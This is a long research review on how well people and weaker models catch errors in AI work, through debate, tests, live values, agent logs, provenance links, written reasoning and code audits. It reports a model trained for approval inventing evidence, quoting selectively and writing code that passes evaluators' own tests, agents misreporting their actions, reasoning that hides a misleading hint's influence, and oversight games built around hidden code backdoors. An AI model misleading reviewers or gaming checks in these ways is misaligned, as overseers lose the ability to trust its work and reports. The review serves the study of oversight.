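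Models did worse at editing images than at any of the work above. In a small extension of DELEGATE-52, Laban and colleagues ran six image-editing workflows on nine image models. None scored above 65% after two edits, and the best scored about 30% after 20. Leading models kept 70% to 80% of the content of text documents over 20 edits. Working in text may protect the parts of a document that nobody asked to change, because a model can copy a sentence exactly but often has to redraw a picture. The comparison can't establish this, because the image models were different systems with different training, and the study scored images differently from text.

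The scoring also limits what we can conclude from the comparison between text formats. Laban and colleagues calibrated their scoring programs so that similar damage would lower the score by similar amounts in each domain, but a score of 80% can't mean exactly the same thing for a recipe and a crystal structure. The editing tasks also differ in difficulty. Training data, agreed right answers and ease of editing could all help explain Python's lead. The experiment had no reviewers and no consequences, so expert reviewers and low stakes can't explain it.

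### Human checkers and a model trained for approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is older but still useful for understanding the checking itself, because it tested people on both prose and code. It studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to imitate those ratings, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second rates highly. Wen and colleagues suspected that this training would make wrong answers more convincing.

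Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about a long passage. Each answer came with an argument, and the evaluator could read the passage and had three minutes to decide. Another ten people, all computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience, judged programs written to solve algorithmic problems. They had ten minutes per program and could run it and write their own tests. The table shows how often evaluators approved wrong work, using only the problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

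| Task and training signal | Evaluators | Time limit | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings of similar answers | 35 for both reading tasks | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general chatbot preferences | 35 for both reading tasks | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Code, trained on passing two simple tests | 10 | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

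The models barely improved at either task. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points anyway.

Relative to their starting rates, false positives rose by roughly 60% for code and by 50% to 60% for reading, so the ability to run the work gave no obvious protection against this training. The increase in percentage points was smaller for code, at 18 against about 24 for reading, but the reading rates started higher.

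The changes in the programs suggest why. Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings of programs to train on, so they instead rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the problem set, because their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test an evaluator tried. Afterwards, wrong programs could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests and fail only on inputs the evaluator hadn't thought of. The code also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, which made evaluators rely even more on tests. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs and wrote slightly more tests, but still did worse. This fits the prediction that an artifact loses much of its value once errors shift to places it doesn't cover.

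When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct, which for code meant passing every test in the set (34 per problem on average), the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem was training on a check that was too easy, which isn't a reason to give up on tests.

The readers also had an artifact to inspect, the passage, which was about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,700 words. Reading all of it in three minutes would take about five times an ordinary reading speed, so most evaluators could only skim for relevant lines. The trained model exploited this by inventing evidence or quoting real lines selectively. The evaluators had the source but too little time to check claims against it, which is a different problem from having no source.

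The experiment is very weak evidence about how the fields differ, because the programmers had more than three times as much time, relevant expertise, higher pay for a correct verdict and a different kind of question. Any of these could explain why their false positives were lower at the start. The evidence on code is also limited. Nine of the ten evaluators made more errors after the training, but the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The models were small and dated from 2023 and 2024, so the lasting finding is only that this kind of training can produce the effect.

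### Arguments, quotations and the source itself

Debate is supposed to help a judge who can't check everything alone. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, was the broadest early test of it. The study used 128 questions from each of nine sets, and every question came with a right and a wrong answer. Models filled every role, and the judges were usually weaker than the models arguing.

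In three of the nine sets, the answer was in an article that the judge couldn't see. The debaters quoted from it, and a tool checked whether each quotation appeared there. Judges did better after such a debate than when they answered without help, except for the weakest judge, which didn't improve. Judges did better still when they read the article themselves, without a debate.

That result is one of the more direct pieces of evidence on whether artifacts matter, because the judge and the questions stayed the same and only the material changed. Verified quotations, which are small pieces of the source, helped the judge, and the whole source helped more than any argument about it. But the setting heavily favours the source, because the questions were about the article, which was bound to contain what the judge needed. Most AI work doesn't come with a document that shows conclusively whether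 it is right.

Debate added much less when the judge could already see everything the debaters saw, as in the sets on science, general knowledge, logic and mathematics. One judge, GPT-3.5, did somewhat better with debate than without it, another showed no clear difference, and Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. On questions that combined text with images, there was no clear difference between debate and direct answering. Only Gemini Pro 1.5 could read images, so it was overseeing a copy of itself, and the result is little evidence of how a weak judge would handle images. Code appeared only in one set that mixed it with mathematics, so the paper can't show whether code is easier or harder to oversee than other domains.

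Debate beat consultancy throughout, but consultancy was a weak baseline because the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the consultant chose which answer to argue for. Judges were then about equally convinced whether the consultant was right or wrong. Debate made them much better at noticing a wrong answer and slightly worse at accepting a right one.

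### When a judge can check the criticism

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* shows more clearly what a judge needs from an argument. It uses 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles that require working out a rule from coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. One model proposes an answer and a second says whether it agrees. A weaker judge sees the problem, the answer and the argument, then decides whether the answer is right.

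The table shows the gain over consultancy in macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones.

| Task | Model that answers and criticises | Judge | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4, within chance |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2, within chance |
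| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |

In the three pairings where debate helped, judges approved between 7 and 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected about as many right ones as before. The critic could give them something specific to check. In code this was often a counterexample, an input on which the program goes wrong. For example, if the library's program checks whether a book is late by comparing days of the year, a critic could point to a book due on 28 December and returned on 2 January. The program compares day 2 with day 362 and reports that the book is early, although it is five days late. The judge could see the whole program all along but might not have thought of New Year. Once it has the dates, it can trace the calculation in a few steps without having to trust the critic.

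A counterexample is thus a small test within an argument, which also explains why one critique was enough. Judges who read only the opening statements reached the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. Once the judge has traced the dates and found the mistake, another round of argument can add little. On the code problems, adding a second consultant instead of a critic didn't close the gap, so the benefit didn't come just from having more text to read.

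Both failures were on code, the field with the best artifacts. In those pairings the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, so its critiques could add little. The judges also checked less of the work themselves, even though anyone could trace the programs by hand. In a sample of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic. With a critic, that fell to between 16% and 31%, and the judge mostly summarised what the two sides had said. The weak Qwen judge showed a smaller drop.

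The weak critics and the lazy judges appeared in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which was responsible. It also doesn't show that logic is easier to oversee than code, because the logic pairings used leading commercial models, the code pairings used openly available ones, and the two sets of problems differed greatly in difficulty. Both fields had right answers agreed in advance, so a difference in that respect can't explain the results.

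The same paper briefly describes another comparison in which code had no special advantage. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games: debate, the social deduction game Mafia, a war game, and a game about hidden backdoors in code. They measured each side's skill with Elo ratings, as in chess, so that they could compare games at the same gap in ability. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, oversight succeeded most often in debate, and in every game it succeeded less often as the overseen model grew stronger. Overseers therefore did worse with code they could read line by line than with debate. But deliberately hidden backdoors are hard for anyone to find, and the games define winning differently, so the ranking may depend more on the rules than on what the overseer can inspect.

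### People judging claims they can't check

The judges in the debates described so far were all models. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested human judges on claims about science and technology that most of them would know little about. One claim concerned whether American policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market or only funded early research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The judges had no documents, no verified quotations and nothing they could run, so someone who had never heard of Concorde could consider only whether each side's story made sense.

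Each person chose an answer before the debate and again after it. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group, each person questioned a single AI consultant, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. (The whole study had 507 participants, but they were spread over five experiments.)

So people can benefit from a debate without a counterexample or any other artifact to check, though the size of the benefit is less clear. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. The group started below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debates had only made people doubt their answers and guess, about 46 would have been right afterwards, and chance would produce a score at least as far from 46 as 53 is about one time in six. Another group read a debate and then answered a question about a different claim on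 the same topic. They scored 58.4%, which Carro and colleagues did not find significantly better than chance. The strongest result came when Carro and colleagues pooled several people's answers and gave more weight to the confident ones, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results were mixed when models acted as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0% (a drop that could be chance), and that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The paper's title contrasts people with models, but part of that contrast may come from their different starting accuracies. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has fewer errors for a debate to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

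Those starting scores also show how little information the debates conveyed to the people judging them. Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model than the debaters, picked the right statement 85% of the time before reading any argument, so the debaters could evidently identify most of the right answers too. After a debate between two stronger models, people were right 57.6% of the time. In the successful pairings on code and logic, by contrast, the judge came within three points of the critic's own ability to tell right answers from wrong.

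The counterexample may well explain part of the difference, because it lets a judge confirm a point without taking anyone's word for it. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The judges were people in one and models in the other. Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to defend a falsehood, whereas the critic of the code and puzzles could agree with a correct answer. Claims about aviation policy also leave more room for plausible but wrong arguments than programs do, since a program either passes its tests or fails them. Giving half of Carro's readers a source for each disputed fact, and leaving the debates otherwise unchanged, would isolate the effect of the artifact.

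## Controlled experiments that show reviewers more of the work

Several research groups have asked people to review the same kind of AI work with and without extra material, such as tests, live program values, logs, formulas or written explanations. Most of these studies are small, but each stays within one field, which avoids the main problem with comparing fields.

These experiments can test a hypothesis drawn from the cost model, that artifacts a reviewer can run or compare with a source should help more than logs and explanations, which a reviewer can only read.

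### Tests and live values in code

Programmers who ask a model for a short function often get several versions and have to choose one. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues built TiCoder, a tool that prompts the programmer about a test before showing any code, in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024). In their main example, the programmer wants a function that returns true when a string consists of two runs of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The instruction mentions only "sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore", so a model could reasonably allow three runs.

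TiCoder has the model write a batch of programs and tests, then runs every test on every program. Suppose the model writes three of each. Program A allows a capital letter at the start and any number of runs, B allows any number of runs but no capitals, and C is correct. Each test passes if the function returns true.

| Input | Program A | Program B | Program C | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Hello_world` | passes | fails | fails | 1/2 |
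| `aa_bb_cc` | passes | passes | fails | 1/2 |
| `aa_bb` | passes | passes | passes | 0 |

A test's score is the size of the smaller group of programs (those that pass or those that fail) divided by the size of the larger. TiCoder asks about a high-scoring test first, because either answer will rule out a good share of the programs. If it asks whether `aa_bb_cc` should return true, the programmer says no, and TiCoder deletes A and B. The last test can't narrow the choice, since all three programs pass it.

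Until the programmer answers, TiCoder ranks A first because A passes the most tests. Two of the three tests are wrong in the same way as the faulty programs. Wang and colleagues described this danger when one model writes both the programs and the tests. The programmer's answer is the only independent evidence in the process, and it takes a few seconds to give.

Fifteen programmers, some from industry and some PhD students, tried three versions of the assistant on three tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, four of them faulty. In the first version, participants saw all five programs. In the second, they said whether each of two tests should pass, and the assistant deleted the programs that didn't match their answers. In the third, they saw only the tests' inputs and had to supply the correct outputs. Participants were right 40% of the time with the first version, 84% with the pass-or-fail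 questions and 64% when they supplied outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant (p = 0.001). Participants reported less mental workload with both versions that used tests, and neither took longer on average.

Part of this gain comes from having fewer programs to choose from. If the mistakes in the first group were spread evenly over the four faulty programs, deleting one would raise 40% to about 47%, and deleting two would raise it to 57%, still well below 84%. The tests also gave people a starting point. Everyone could copy the programs into an editor and run them, but of the three people who failed the underscore task without the provided tests, one ran nothing and the other two wrote their own tests and missed the bug.

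People made new mistakes when they had to supply the outputs themselves. One task was to find the smallest whole number, counting from 0, missing from a sorted list. When the assistant proposed 0 as the answer for the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone accepted it. When it left the answer blank, half the participants entered 3, which made TiCoder delete the correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

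In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) studied live programming, which displays the values a program computes next to the lines that compute them and updates them whenever the code changes. Of the 17 participants, mostly students, eight had live values and nine had a Run button and could add print statements. Everyone judged the same two sets of five AI suggestions, with ten minutes per set. The suggestions in one set were meant to find the most common pair of letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair if there was a tie, and none were correct. Those in the other were meant to calculate statistics from a table about dogs, and two were correct.

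All six failed reviews occurred in the group without live values. Three people accepted a program that handled ties wrongly, and three ran out of time on the dog table before reaching a verdict. On each task, three of the nine people in this group failed, while none of the eight people with live values did. Chance would produce such a split about one time in five (p = 0.206). One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine failed at least once. Comparing the number of people who failed at least once makes the difference less likely to be chance (p is about 0.03), but this comparison was chosen after the results were known.

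How people missed the tie is more informative than the p-values. One of those who accepted a faulty program relied on a code comment that wrongly described it as resolving ties alphabetically. With live values, five of the eight participants saw two pairs with the same count on the screen and realised that the program had picked the wrong one. They could have got the same information from a print statement, but only if they had already suspected a tie.

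### Reading an agent's log

Agents that browse the web leave a record made up of a plan, a line of text for each action, and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether people can catch an agent's mistakes from such a record, each with twelve employees of a large technology company.

In the first, participants worked with the agent on everyday tasks. One was to calculate what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. Another task was to put a pizza in an online shopping cart. One participant also ordered two side dishes, read in the log that the agent had added three items, and believed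 it, although the cart held only two.

The second study compared three summaries of the record:

- **A flowchart** of the agent's actions, in order.
- **A short text** with links from its statements to screenshots.
- **A specification** listing what the answer had to satisfy and what the agent had assumed, for example that the family lived outside Washington State.

Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference. Participants who approved wrong answers often said that the agent's steps looked reasonable. This mistake is easy to make with the flowchart, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still read the wrong price from the page.

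For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the full record, highlighted the relevant text and screenshots, and added links to the websites. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary record. Half of the answers were wrong. Accuracy was 77.1% with the new interface (37 of 48 verdicts correct) and 72.9% with the ordinary record (35 of 48). The standardised effect was 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the result is compatible with anything from a moderate harm to a large benefit.

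On average, participants approved 11 of the 24 wrong answers in both conditions, so the new interface did not reduce false positives. This implies that the two extra correct verdicts came from correct answers that people had rejected when they used the ordinary record.

Speed and confidence changed more. Participants who caught a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds instead of 271, but the interval for that difference includes zero. Those who approved a wrong answer were more confident about it (4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale), and the interval for that difference barely excludes zero. These results are roughly what the cost model predicts for a process record.

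The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, based on the agent's account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. Reviewers could click through to the evidence, but the tick made that seem less necessary. Participants could also use a web browser in both conditions, and many did the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the interfaces.

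A better display does help people find facts in a log. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight people answer questions about the work of research agents, such as how the agents spent their time and which files they produced. With a clearer display, participants took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 (p = 0.023) and got 93% right instead of 80% (p = 0.031). The log contained the answers to all of these questions, but a reviewer deciding whether an agent's result is right often needs something the log doesn't contain, such as the youth price the agent never found.

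### Approving a spreadsheet step by step

Spreadsheets look like a better case for inspection because their formulas are visible. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces Pista, an Excel agent that pauses after each substantial step to show the new formula, the cells it reads and the cells it fills. The user can ask about the step, correct it, or branch off to try another approach while keeping the original.

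Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one financial task with Pista and another with a version that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. Each task had five requirements, and participants met an average of 53% of them with Pista and 50% with the other version. This small difference is weak evidence of any effect because results varied so much between people (the standard deviations were 31 and 40 percentage points). Participants understood the work better with Pista. When asked what the agent had done and why, they made an average of 4.4 relevant points with Pista and 2.9 with the other version (p = 0.015), including more about how the formulas worked.

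Participants also trusted Pista more, and one "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Being less thorough would be reasonable with a reliable agent, but almost half of the requirements in this study remained unmet. Sabouri and colleagues suggest that trust built by taking part in the work is better calibrated than trust in a finished product. They didn't measure whether participants trusted correct steps more than faulty ones, so their results don't establish this.

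Pista is an imperfect test of the hypothesis for other reasons too. Participants succeeded by finishing a task in the time available, which is different from recognising wrong work. The comparison group could also see the formulas by clicking on the cells. Only six of the sixteen participants used the feature that lays out the computation, while fifteen used branching, which let them try another version and compare the outcomes. Branching seems to have appealed to them more than reading how the current version worked.

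### Links from a claim to its analysis

Suppose a chatbot analyses a shop's web traffic and reports that 31.3% of South African mobile users abandon their carts. That could be a share of all those users or only of those who put something in a cart. Law, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, let the reader point at the number and see the steps behind it. The chatbot selected mobile sessions from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first. The 31.3% is therefore a share of all the users. Among those who added an item, about 46.5% abandoned their carts.

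Law and colleagues tested these links in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. A third saw only the statements, a third also saw Python code with its printed output, and a third saw the steps and results. In the first experiment, every statement was true. Both kinds of explanation made people rate the statements as much more accurate, with no significant difference between code and links. This result alone doesn't rule out the possibility that explanations make people more likely to believe any statement, true or false.

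In the second experiment, four of the ten statements contained errors. In two, the analysis was right but the chatbot misreported it, for example by turning a ratio of 1,844 into "over 2,000". In the other two, the analysis left out a filter, so that a claim about shoppers aged 45 to 70 described shoppers of all ages. Participants rated each statement from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate).

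| What participants saw | True statements | False statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 | −0.52 |
| Code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 | 2.37 |
| Linked steps and results, with errors in red | 2.79 | −2.17 | 4.96 |

People who saw only the statements thought the false ones slightly more accurate than the true ones. Those with links separated the two very well, but the interface had marked the false claims and the contradicting figures in red, so in effect they were accepting the tool's labels. The labels were always right in this experiment. With a checker that misses errors or marks true statements as false, the same trust could do harm.

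The code condition is better evidence about people, since nothing was marked. Showing participants the code and its output lowered their rating of false statements by 1.6 points compared with no explanation (p < 0.001), even though more than half of that group had little or no coding experience. The printed output may explain this, because someone who can't read Python can still compare 1,844 with 2,000. The output wouldn't help if the code left out a filter, because it would match the false claim and only the code would show the mistake. The average rating for false statements was still about zero, so many participants were left unsure. They were also giving opinions and didn't have to make a decision based on the analysis.

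### Results the agent could have reached

An agent can report an analysis honestly and correctly and still mislead the reader, because many questions allow several defensible methods, which can give opposite answers. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when reviewers can see the analyses an agent didn't choose.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but weren't experts. They considered two questions: whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs, and whether the size of a group of capuchin monkeys affects its chance of winning a fight. For each question there were nine analyses based on methods that expert analysts had judged defensible, and the results ranged from negative to positive. For one question a participant saw a single analysis, always the highest or the lowest of the nine, with the reasons for each choice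 and the code. For the other, the participant saw three or all nine side by side. Participants recorded what they believed before and afterwards, which gives a measure of how much they relied on the result:

weight of advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (value shown − initial belief)

Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and moves to 6 gives that result a weight of 0.6. Seeing several analyses lowered the average weight on an extreme result by 0.28 (interval 0.15 to 0.41), so this person would have moved to about 3 instead. Participants also ended up closer to the middle of the nine results. They spent 138 seconds longer on average and reported a higher mental load. Seeing nine analyses rather than three made little further difference.

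Some of this effect is almost guaranteed, since the display with several analyses includes the middle result and the opposite extreme. There was also no correct answer, so the experiment can't be used to measure false positives. But reading the reasons and the code wasn't enough to make people think of other methods. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific alternative, such as another statistical model.

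### Written reasoning as a record

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, for essays and medical questions as well as for code, so any field can have a record of the process. If reviewers could rely on this record, a lack of other artifacts would matter much less.

Researchers often test how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer by adding a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question. The hint, such as a user's stated opinion, points to a wrong option. If the model picks that option, an accurate account of its reasoning should mention the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time.

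Newer results vary widely between models. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 answers in which one of 12 openly available models had followed a misleading hint. Each model produced a long stretch of thinking and a shorter answer for the user. The two differed in how they treated the hint in 55.4% of cases, with rates from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. A reviewer who sees only the answer may therefore miss an influence that is plain in the thinking. Companies don't always show users the thinking, and even complete thinking can leave out what influenced the answer.

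Hints are an artificial test of faithfulness. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* instead inserts errors into a model's reasoning and tracks how they affect what the model writes next. How much the reasoning text affects the answer depends on the difficulty of the task. So a model's faithfulness score on one set of questions is a poor guide to how far a reviewer can trust its reasoning on another set.

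*Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work that separates faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well a reader can oversee a model through its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people read chains of reasoning that contained deliberate flaws, and omissions were the hardest to detect. Agreement with the answer influenced readers' trust most, and those who missed a flaw trusted the model about as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

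*AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested ways of explaining an AI's suggestions to people making decisions about tutoring. People were more likely to follow a wrong suggestion when it came with written reasoning, while highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect.

Fok and Weld argue that even unfaithful reasoning can help if a reader can check each step, as in long multiplication. A reader has no similar way to check the statement that a tutor's reply was encouraging. So although models can produce reasoning in every field, it is more useful in fields that already have ways to check it.

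### Running, comparing and only reading

A direct test of the hypothesis needs to give people different kinds of material for checking the same answers. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) comes close. People checked AI-generated answers using the source document as a PDF, passages retrieved from it, or an AI's explanation of whether the answer was right. The explanation led people to accept more answers and miss more errors. They trusted the explanation no more than the PDF or the passages, but it increased their trust in the AI that had produced the answers. When the answers were lists or summaries, people were somewhat less accurate with passages than with the whole document, possibly because the evidence for such answers is scattered.

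Reviewers therefore did better when they read a source than when they read an opinion about it, as the hypothesis predicts. The experiments on code, agents and data are harder to interpret because the comparison groups already had a lot of material to work with.

| Extra material | What the comparison group already had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tests to confirm or reject | Programs they could run | Correct choices rose from 40% to 84% |
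| Live values | Programs and a Run button | Six failed reviews without live values, none with them |
| Checklist and links for an agent's log | The log, screenshots and a web browser | Reviewers approved 11 of 24 wrong answers either way |
| Formulas explained step by step | The finished sheet with its formulas | Requirements met rose from 50% to 53% |
| Linked analysis with errors in red | Code and its output | Rating of false claims fell from 0.03 to −2.17 |
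| Alternative analyses | One analysis with its code | Weight on an extreme result fell by 0.28 |

In the first four rows, people without the extra material could already run the work or consult a source, but they often didn't, or they looked in the wrong place. These experiments therefore mostly compare an easy check with a laborious one. That comparison is useful for software, but much less so for a flat picture or a finished song, where the reviewer may have nothing to run.

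The results fit a narrower hypothesis better. Extra material seems to reduce errors when it shows the reviewer something that could contradict the AI's answer and that doesn't rest on the AI's own account. The question about `aa_bb_cc`, the two letter pairs with equal counts and the printed 1,844 all did this. The green ticks in the web agent's checklist were just as easy to see, but they repeated the agent's account, and false positives did not change. Pista's formulas were real, but a reader can't tell that a plausible formula is wrong without knowing what it should have been. Alternative analyses helped, even though they were only something to read, because each one was a possible objection to the result shown.

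The evidence for this version is suggestive at best. The two clearest improvements in telling right work from wrong came from TiCoder and the linked claims, and in both the tool did part of the checking, by deleting programs or colouring errors red. Participants also had good reason to be suspicious, since four in ten of Law and colleagues' statements, half of the web agent's answers in the final study and four in five of the programs in the TiCoder tasks were wrong. A reviewer at work who finds an error in only one of fifty documents may stop opening the log.

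## Audits of code that passed its tests

Tests produced one of the clearest improvements in those experiments by exposing wrong programs. At work, reviewers mostly see programs that have already passed, because agents can run the tests before handing over their code. The quality of those programs matters for other fields too, because essays, pictures and songs look hard to check when compared with code.

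### Eighteen tasks and no mergeable change

In August 2025, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with a reviewer's judgement. It used 18 tasks from two large open-source projects: 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from the Python testing tool hypothesis. The projects' maintainers, who look after the code and decide what enters it, had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks without seeing the tests the human authors had written for them.

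One task was to write a function that extracts part of a text and counts each emoji as one character, even if the computer stores it as several. The human author had written 26 tests. In one, the function receives tulip, pizza and pointing-hand emojis and must return the pizza.

The agent's work passed all the tests in 38% of attempts (95% interval ±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read 15 of the changes and judged that none could be merged into the project's main code without revision. The table shows how many had each of five kinds of fault.

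| Fault | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, linting or typing problems | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality, such as brittle or unreadable code | 64% | 50% |

Three of the four passing changes did what the task asked, so the tests were mostly accurate for what they covered. The other faults, such as a missing manual page, can't be found by checking a function's output. METR estimated that a passing change needed another 26 minutes of human work, about a third of the time a maintainer had taken for the whole task. Its researchers found these faults by inspecting another artifact, the source text, and comparing it with the human version. The audit is therefore evidence against treating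 a passed test as proof that a change needs no more work, but not against relying on artifacts in general.

Four passing changes is a very small sample. Even if half of all passing changes were mergeable, all four would be unmergeable one time in sixteen. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent.

### What maintainers would accept

Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and METR has since made a larger comparison. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who or what had written them. Five models wrote the changes, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes addressed bug reports and requests from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that scores models by running tests.

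METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. After correcting for this strictness, METR still estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some rejections were for style, but others were because the change broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

The maintainers also looked at 31 AI changes, across 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid change. Failing these tests is therefore strong evidence that a change is bad, while passing them is much weaker evidence that it is good.

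The 68% acceptance rate means that almost a third of the time, maintainers rejected a change their own project had once accepted, which also weakens the idea that code has agreed right answers. The issues were old and the maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, which may explain some of the rejections. METR adds that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, so its results don't show that the agents were incapable of meeting the maintainers' demands.

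Being merged into a real project doesn't guarantee that code is good either. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examined AI-generated changes meant to reorganise code without altering what it does. Projects merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes added warnings from Pylint, a program that flags poor style and likely errors, although they often removed old ones too. Some added security warnings that nobody visibly discussed.

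*Are LLMs not getting better?*, a commentary on METR's merge rates, said that nobody had measured such rates as carefully for models after Sonnet 4.5. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) partly fills the gap. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The developers spent over 40 hours on each task. Some criteria cover things the instructions leave out, such as fixing the same bug where it occurs elsewhere in the program. In October 2026, the highest scores were 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

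These scores aren't merge rates, because a change earns partial credit once it meets every essential criterion. The tasks are also much larger than METR's, so 45.5% shouldn't be read as a modest improvement on zero. Cognition's checks often found edge cases that the original human authors had missed, and in 80% of tasks its reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

METR's measurements from November 2026 show a similar unevenness at a higher level of ability. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered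 none of them useful.

### Reviews that describe the defect and approve the patch

Many teams now have one AI review what another has written. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each review the same 90 patches, or changes to code. Agents had written the patches for Django, a framework for building websites, and all 90 had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Shen and colleagues classed 35 as correct and 55 as wrong, nearly all of the 55 because they failed stricter tests built by other researchers.

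Each reviewing model received the issue, the patch and the whole codebase. It could run commands and write its own tests, but it couldn't see the stricter tests or the official fix. Each model reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering. The table shows how many of the 55 wrong patches each model approved.

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
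|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 |

Even the best setting approved 45% of the wrong patches but rejected only two of the 35 correct ones, so the reviewers erred mostly towards approval. Such a review can still be worthwhile. About one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests fail the stricter ones. At that rate, having Opus review patches at high effort would lower the share of accepted patches that are wrong from 16.7% to 8.8%, at about 12 cents per review.

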